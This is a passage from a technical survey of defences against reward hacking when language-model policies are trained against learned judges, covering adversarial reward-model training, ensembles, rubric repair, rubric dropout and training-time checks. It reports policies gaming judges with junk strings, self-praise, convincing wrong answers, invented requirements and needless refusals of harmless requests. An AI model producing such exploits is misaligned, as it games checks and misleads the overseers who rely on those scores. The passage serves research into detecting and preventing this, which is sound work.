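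1. They take two reward models, R₁ and R₂. R₁ is the one they want to harden, and R₂ provides a second opinion. In one setting, the two differ only in the random order of their training data.
2. They train an attacker, which starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write responses that R₁ likes and R₂ dislikes. They use reinforcement learning with four responses per prompt.
3. They keep the responses that R₁ rates above the starting model's average and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly (more than 1.96 standard deviations above the usual disagreement).
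4. They pair each of these with an ordinary response to the same prompt, chosen from those that R₁ rates above average. The ordinary response counts as preferred and the attacker's as rejected.
5. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preference data and train a new reward model from scratch, using the standard pairwise loss.
6. They attack the new reward model in the same way, and stop when the attacks no longer work. This took two rounds.

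The attacker's reward for a response is

R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ > T

R₁ − C, otherwise

where T is the average score that R₁ gives the starting model on that prompt, λ is a weight of 8 to 12, and C is a penalty large enough to make the second case always worse. Suppose λ is 10, T is 0 and C is 25. A response that R₁ scores at 1.5 and R₂ at −2 earns 1.5 + 20 = 21.5. A good response, scored at 2.5 and 2, earns 2.5 − 20 = −17.5. One that R₁ scores at −0.5 earns −25.5, whatever R₂ makes of it. The attacker therefore does best with responses that only R₁ overrates.

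Both parts of this reward were necessary. In a test with a larger reward model as the gold standard, 93% of attacks met a strict definition of success. The success rate fell to 16% when the two models had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold T.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human graders checked a sample of about 50 attacks on each model and confirmed 79% to 100% of them. Language models were less reliable at checking the attacks. For the second model, humans confirmed 83% of the attacks and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%.

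Policies trained against the hardened reward models kept improving in quality for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so adversarial training mostly delayed the decline in quality. This gives a developer more time to stop training but doesn't produce a much better policy.

Ordinary training takes 224 hours on Nvidia's A100 processors, of which 32 go to the reward model and 192 to the policy. Each adversarial round adds 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model. Two rounds bring the total to 672 hours, three times the usual amount.

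Policies did best when Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs, and got worse with more. The researchers suspect that the attacks were too similar to each other and the reward model overfitted to them, much as Omni-Judge seems to have done.

The method also can't find responses that both reward models overrate. This is a serious gap, because Zhou's experiments showed that judges from different companies often accept the same convincing wrong answers.

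It could also punish good responses that R₂ rates poorly, since nobody checks the labels. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by training an attacker against an auditor, a network that uses the reward model's internal activations to detect exploits. An attacker's response counts strongly as an exploit only if it outscores the preferred response and departs from the rejected response in a different direction than the preferred response does.

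### Updating the judge while the policy trains

A separate attacker may look for exploits that the real policy would never find. Joint training avoids this by updating the judge on what the policy is writing at the time. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, did this with a reference-based reward model that outputs a score and no rationale. Each training step has two stages:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
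2. A rule-based program picks out one correct response. Another language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program checks that the answer really is wrong. The reward model then learns to score the correct version above the altered one.

In a test on 1,098 responses, the rule-based program accepted only 63% of the correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. It is therefore better suited to collecting correct examples than to assigning rewards.

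The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model, never updated | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Reward model, updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while its accuracy collapsed. That reward model had scored 89.4% on the math part of VerifyBench, higher than any xVerify model Hong and colleagues tested. With updates to the reward model, the policy's reward stayed near 0.5, and the reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench barely changed.

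The altered solutions were ordinary wrong answers, not known exploits, so it's unclear why they protected the reward model so well. They may have trained it to attend to the final answer, which would make many exploits fail at once. Hong and colleagues didn't test this, though they could have, for example by updating the reward model on another model's solutions.

The updated reward model beat the rule-based program by only about half a point. In this form, *Cooper* requires a program that can check answers, and a developer who has one gains little from adding *Cooper*. The method also needs another language model to write the wrong answers, and extra computation for the updates.

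*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also compares frozen and updated verifiers. As the policy improved, the frozen verifier gave more wrong verdicts, counting false positives and false negatives together. Updating the verifier jointly with the policy reduced these errors and improved results on all five benchmarks.

DeepSeek's proof judge is the clearest example of a judge that writes a rationale. Shao and colleagues alternated between improving the judge and training the policy against it. As the policy's proofs became harder to check, they put more computation into checking each one and used the results as new training labels, without human graders. They also trained the judge to name only real flaws, so the model's strong contest results don't show how much the retraining contributed.

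### When the policy and the judge are the same model

Joint training is riskier if the same model writes and judges the responses, because an update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient instead of improving the responses.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, call the extreme case "always-yes collapse". Their model judged its own responses against a list of requirements. They converted each judgment to a yes or no, and the reward was the share of requirements that got a yes. Without safeguards, the reward rose while accuracy on IFEval, which a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

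Dash and colleagues added two safeguards to self-judging. They keep training the model as a judge on examples with known verdicts, including some from earlier in training, and they penalize it for giving more yes verdicts overall. They say self-judging needs safeguards of this kind to work.

A shared model can also fail in the opposite direction. *V₁* (2026) describes training one model to write solutions and to score them, with hidden tests as the gold standard. The judge earns reward only if its score is within 0.2 of the truth, so a noncommittal 0.5 earns nothing. If the judge is trained on pairs of wrong solutions, the model can start to write empty ones, which are easy to recognize as wrong and so earn the judge full reward. The judge then scores accurately only because the model has stopped writing useful solutions.

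Both failures are easy to detect when a program can check the answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the policy and judge can also adapt to each other and settle on a new, hidden form of reward hacking. It also reports that a model's own reward signals often fail to produce a reliable judge without outside human preference data. The labeled examples in *Soft-SVeRL* and the rule-based program in *Cooper* both supply some outside information.

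### Judges that become too strict

Every method in this section trains the judge to reject more responses, so a lower false-positive rate doesn't by itself show that the judge is better. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a scalar reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Strictness does the most harm on hard problems. If only one of eight responses is correct and the judge rejects it along with the others, the policy learns nothing from that problem. With a judge like AceMath-7B-RM, this would happen about 39% of the time. If several responses are correct and the judge rejects only some of them, GRPO makes those correct responses less likely.

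Still, wrongly rejecting answers seems less dangerous than wrongly accepting them. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case with a rule-based verifier that rejected every response in English. At first the verifier rejected nearly all correct answers, but this mostly delayed learning. A Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. An OLMo policy got past the language detector by repeating English words.

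These policies could recover because they found a kind of correct answer that the verifier accepted. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the policy can't learn from that subject, and its performance there can at best level off. The workarounds were also unwanted habits. For example, a judge that had learned to reject short responses might teach a policy to pad correct answers.

A developer should measure how many correct answers a retrained judge accepts, separately for each subject and style of answer. The test should use responses from the current policy, because an average over older responses could hide the kind of correct answer the judge has started to reject.

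## Ensembles, evidence requirements and other changes to the reward

Retraining a judge requires examples of the exploits, and developers who rent a judge from another company usually can't retrain it. They can still change how many judges vote, what evidence a judge must cite before it gives credit, which criteria count, and when training stops.

### Why several judges fail together

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several judges. Under the strictest rule, a response earns reward only if all of them accept it. If three judges each accepted half of the wrong answers and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the wrong answers would earn reward.

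But if judges without a reference answer all respond to how plausible an answer looks, as Zhou suggests, they will often fail together. In Zhou's model, where judge i accepts a wrong answer of plausibility s with probability qᵢ(s), the false-positive rate of the whole ensemble is

FPR_all = E[q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s)] ≥ FPR₁ · FPR₂ · FPR₃

where E is the average over wrong answers. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and each judge accepts 90% of those, but only 10% of the rest. Each judge's false-positive rate is still 50%. All three accept 72.9% of the plausible answers and 0.1% of the others, which makes 36.5% overall. If training then teaches the policy to write only plausible wrong answers, the figure rises to 72.9%, and a fourth judge of the same kind would lower it only to 65.6%.

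The formula assumes that judges err independently on answers of equal plausibility. If they also share other blind spots, the ensemble does worse than the formula predicts. Switching to a majority vote doesn't help. Zhou proves that any rule under which an extra acceptance can never hurt a response will accept more plausible wrong answers at least as often as less plausible ones.

Zhou tested the strictest rule with Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on grade-school math. As before, the judges scored answers before any explanation. After the Qwen policy trained on its own verdicts, the three judges together still accepted 55% of its wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average over three runs. The table compares the ensemble with its strictest member.

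| Wrong answers graded | Strictest single judge | All judges must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, before self-training (three judges) | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen policy, after self-training, one run | 56.8% | 55.2% |
| Gemma policy, before self-training (two judges) | 34.5% | 32% |
| Gemma policy, after self-training, two runs | 62% and 64% | 54% and 61% |
| Programs by an untrained policy (three judges) | 25.7% | 16.4% |

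In mathematics, requiring every judge to approve an answer was hardly better than using the strictest judge alone. In the run in the second row, the ensemble also accepted only about 64% of correct answers, so it barely separated them from incorrect ones. The ensemble helped more on programs, but no policy had trained against those judges.

Zhou then rewarded the policy only when all three judges accepted its answer. Over three runs on 128 test questions, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, a judge not used in the reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers at first and 85% by the end. Its acceptance rate had risen less, from 57% to 77%, when the policy trained only on its own verdicts, although that test used different questions.

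This is likely because a unanimous reward selects for exploits that transfer. A wrong answer that fools only Gemma gets no reward, so training reinforces wrong answers that fool all three judges, and those are probably the most likely to fool a fourth.

An ensemble could still help against exploits that work on only one judge. For example, Qwen3.6-35B usually accepts "{" as an answer, but Lyu and colleagues found that xVerify almost never does, so giving xVerify a veto would block that exploit. To catch convincing wrong answers, at least one judge would have to rely on something other than plausibility, for example by solving the problem before seeing the answer.

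### Making the judge quote its evidence

Some policies earn credit by describing content that they never provide. Wang, Shi and colleagues tried to catch this by making the judge show which words in the response earn each criterion. Their most detailed version uses GPT-4o-mini:

1. The prompt numbers the lines of the response and tells the judge to ignore any instructions in them.
2. For each criterion, the judge gives two verdicts: whether an ordinary grader would accept the response, and whether it still deserves credit once claims and other shortcuts don't count.
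3. The judge copies one or two supporting passages with their line numbers, then explains its decision. If the support comes from the response as a whole, it says so and quotes nothing.
4. A script checks that each quotation appears in the cited line exactly, down to capitals and spacing.
5. The original weights turn the verdicts into a score, and penalties for negative criteria stay in force.

The judge may withdraw credit only if it is highly confident that a shortcut has replaced the content. In a simpler version for Qwen3-32B, a script removes credit if the quotation is missing or is only a heading or a request for an answer.

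The regraded scores showed that the quotation check itself added little. One reason may be that the GPT-4o-mini prompt lists the verdicts before the quotations, so a judge that follows the list decides first and looks for support afterward. Asking for the quotation first might make the judge more careful, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two orders.

A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the response, not that they are true. A judge can accurately quote a sentence that places Paris in Asia, and under its prompt, it must not treat ordinary mistakes or hallucinations as reward hacking. "The partition function Z is derived" would also pass the script, so only the judge's reading can exclude it. The exemption for whole-response qualities leaves another gap, because it gives the script nothing to check.

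Mahmoud and colleagues found that 36% of wrongly given credits went to responses that met only part of a multi-part criterion. A quotation for that part would look like proper evidence for the whole criterion, so a developer could split these criteria or ask for one quotation per part.

Wang and colleagues used quotations to regrade and evaluate responses, never as a training reward. A policy trained against a judge that requires quotations might learn to write short, quotable sentences with invented facts in them. Quotations would also take more computation. Their training judge returned only true or false for each criterion and had at most 512 tokens for the whole rubric, which leaves little room for quotations.

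### Repairing rubrics before training

If a rubric has a gap, even a perfect judge will reward bad responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training starts. Several language-model agents work on the rubric for one question at a time:

1. An attacker writes a response that should satisfy the rubric despite a serious defect, and names the defect.
2. A judge grades the response on each criterion with a pass or fail. The attack continues only if the response gets full marks.
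3. A second judge, which evaluates quality without relying on the rubric, confirms that the defect is present and serious.
4. A repair agent rewrites the rubric. The first judge must now fail the response on at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria survive.
5. The cycle repeats up to seven times, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

For the response about Paris, the repaired rubric also checks the other facts in the answer. The procedure may also correct for some of the judge's errors. An attack can succeed because the judge wrongly gives full marks, and the new wording then has to make the same judge reject the response.

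Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality on nine sets of paired responses with known preferences. They counted how often the better response scored higher under each rubric, with half credit for ties.

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Repaired, but the attacker only describes possible defects | 71.7% |
| Repaired using responses without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
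| Strongest competing method | 74.0% |
| Full procedure | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticize its own rubrics helped little on average and made them less accurate on two of the nine test sets. The attacks were useful because they produced a complete bad response that the agents could check. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only slightly, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

In some cases, the choice of model affected accuracy more than repairing the rubrics did. On JudgeBench, a test with difficult questions, repair raised the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%. GLM-5.1's rubrics started at 85.4% and gained less than a percentage point.

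Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 questions. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the direct rubrics, and 33.6% with the repaired ones.

These scores don't show how much reward hacking the repairs prevented, because GPT-4.1 graded all of the final responses and the policies trained by Liu and colleagues had fooled it. Yang and colleagues describe their best evidence, a lead that remains after adjusting for length and style, as indirect. The agents can also make mistakes. If the quality judge wrongly confirms a defect, the new rubric will penalize good answers.

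### Dropping criteria at random

Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to a single fixed set of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* borrows a remedy for overfitting from neural networks, where dropout means switching off random units during training. At each training step, a random share f of a rubric's criteria doesn't count toward the reward. At least three always remain. The reward is

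R = Σₖ mₖwₖsₖ / Σₖ mₖwₖ

where sₖ is the judge's yes-or-no verdict on criterion k, wₖ the weight, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. All responses to a prompt share the same selection, because otherwise one response could beat another just by drawing easier criteria.

Dropout adds noise to the comparison between responses without changing which ones do better on average. The noise is greatest when a response owes its lead to one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of counting, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. The researchers think this noise slows the learning of shortcuts that satisfy only one criterion,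 though they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

GPT-4o-mini graded the Qwen3 policies during training, scoring all criteria in one call. The paper describes the grader's verdicts but no rationales. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold score on separate test questions. In the table, "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600, and all scores are percentages.

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropped | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
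|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest science policy still lost about 12 points from its peak. Training it without dropout and keeping the best checkpoint would have given 67.5%, well above the late score of any dropout run. So dropout mainly helps developers who train too long or can't tell when to stop. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

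Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a slightly lower late score than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's responses led to an even lower late score of 27.0%. Those may be the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It gave higher gold scores than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

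Even so, dropout probably can't stop a shortcut that satisfies many criteria at once. If a judge accepts a response's claim that "all instructions are followed", the response gets credit whichever criteria remain.

### Blocking patterns and penalizing drift

A developer who notices an exploit can write a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues blocked one junk pattern in each of four runs, and each time the policy exploited another. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

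The filters recognized all 6,123 junk answers in a labeled collection and flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions. But Lyu and colleagues had planted 14 patterns in these policies, so when a filter blocked one, another was always available. A filter may stay effective for longer if the policy has only one exploit that it produces often enough to learn.

Many developers also penalize the policy for drifting from its starting model. Training then maximizes

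average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Such a penalty prevented neither the reward hacking that Liu and colleagues saw with score-only judges nor the collapse into "Thought process:" in Zhao and colleagues' run.

A rough calculation suggests why a KL penalty may not stop this exploit. Suppose the starting policy writes only "Thought process:" in 0.4% of its responses. Doing so every time adds −ln 0.004, or about 5.5 units, of KL divergence per response. If the switch raises the average reward from 0.2 to 0.9, the gain outweighs the penalty unless the penalty coefficient β is above 0.7/5.5, or about 0.13. Wang, Shi and colleagues used 0.001. These numbers aren't exact because implementations measure the divergence in different ways, but the penalty for adopting an exploit that the policy already produces occasionally is small. A long, improved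 answer can differ from the old one at hundreds of tokens, so a penalty strong enough to stop the exploit could also block real progress.

### Measuring the risk before training

A developer who knows the likely exploits can estimate their exposure in advance. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy, about 5% of the number in one training run, and tested the judge on the exact strings they were worried about. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 samples, its true frequency is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. At 256 responses per step, that bound allows at most 0.19 rewards per step, about a tenth of the lowest exposure at which a pattern took hold in the main runs. The audit can't cover patterns that nobody has thought of, and it describes only the starting policy, so a developer should repeat it during training.

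For convincing wrong answers, Zhou suggests a simpler risk score:

risk = (1 − accuracy) · FPR

Risk is the share of all responses, before training, that are wrong but that the judge accepts. According to Zhou, it ranks settings by how far the judge's verdicts will diverge from the truth. It separates very different settings, but Zhou's figures for four sizes of Qwen3 don't follow the ranking. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest risk, at 0.30, but the second-largest gap between verdicts and truth after training, at 0.62. The 14-billion-parameter model had a risk of 0.35 and the smallest gap, at 0.53. Checks during training are therefore still needed when the risk is low.

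### Checking during training and deciding when to stop

The most direct safeguard is a regular gold check on a sample of current responses. Lyu and colleagues did this every 10 steps, using a program to check 200 responses. *Rubric Dropout* did it every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token as its training judge. If a run grades 1,000 responses per step, checking another 1,000 with such a judge every 20 steps would roughly double the cost of judging, while checking 200 would add about a fifth.

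Whether the gold score is rising or falling matters more than how far it is from the reward, since a constant gap may only mean that the gold judge is stricter. A single low gold score may be due to chance. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited only after two consecutive evaluations, and a similar rule would work for stopping. The developer would end the run when the gold score has been clearly below its best value twice in a row, then go back to the best checkpoint. That checkpoint may have scored highest partly by luck, so the developer should measure its final quality on new prompts.

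This rule fails if the gold judge also rewards the exploit. In the runs where Liu and colleagues' policy learned to refuse harmless requests, the gold score kept rising, so the rule would never have stopped them. The score did suddenly start to rise faster, which should prompt a developer to read some responses. A change in the form of the responses can also be a warning. In the science run without dropout, for example, every late response reached the length limit.

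### Defenses tested against each exploit

The table includes defenses from earlier sections. Blank cells mark pairs that these studies did not test. The table omits the drift penalty tested by Liu and colleagues because they measured its effect on the gold score, not on a particular exploit.

| Defense | Near-empty or junk answers | Convincing wrong answers | Claims about the response's own quality | Text shaped to the criteria | Invented policies or requirements |
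|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial augmentation | Li, Wu and Liu: no collapse in short runs with a small policy | | | | |
| Larger or stronger judge | Zhao and colleagues: not reliably safer | Zhou: a 14B judge still accepted 77% | | Mahmoud and colleagues: quality fell less than half as much | Liu and colleagues: also fooled |
| New instructions for the judge | Zhao and colleagues: leaving out the question helped in math | Zhou: 72% accepted despite an order to solve the problem first | Hwang and colleagues: mixed results | | Liu and colleagues: no effect |
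| All judges must accept | | Zhou: 55% to 65% accepted, and 73% after training against the ensemble | | | |
| Judge writes its own answer first | | Zhou: 1.2% accepted in math, less help with code | | | Liu and colleagues: judge copied the invented requirements |
| Quoted evidence | | | Wang and colleagues: scores fell sharply on regrading, not tested as a reward | Wang and colleagues: same for outlines of unwritten answers | |
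| Rubric repair | | | | Yang and colleagues: better rubrics, hacking not measured | |
| Random dropping of criteria | | | | *Rubric Dropout*: smaller late decline, similar peak | |
| Rule or criterion against a known pattern | Lyu and colleagues: another pattern took over | | *AdvancedIF*: self-praise stopped | | |
| Drift penalty | Zhao and colleagues: a small penalty didn't prevent collapse | | | | |
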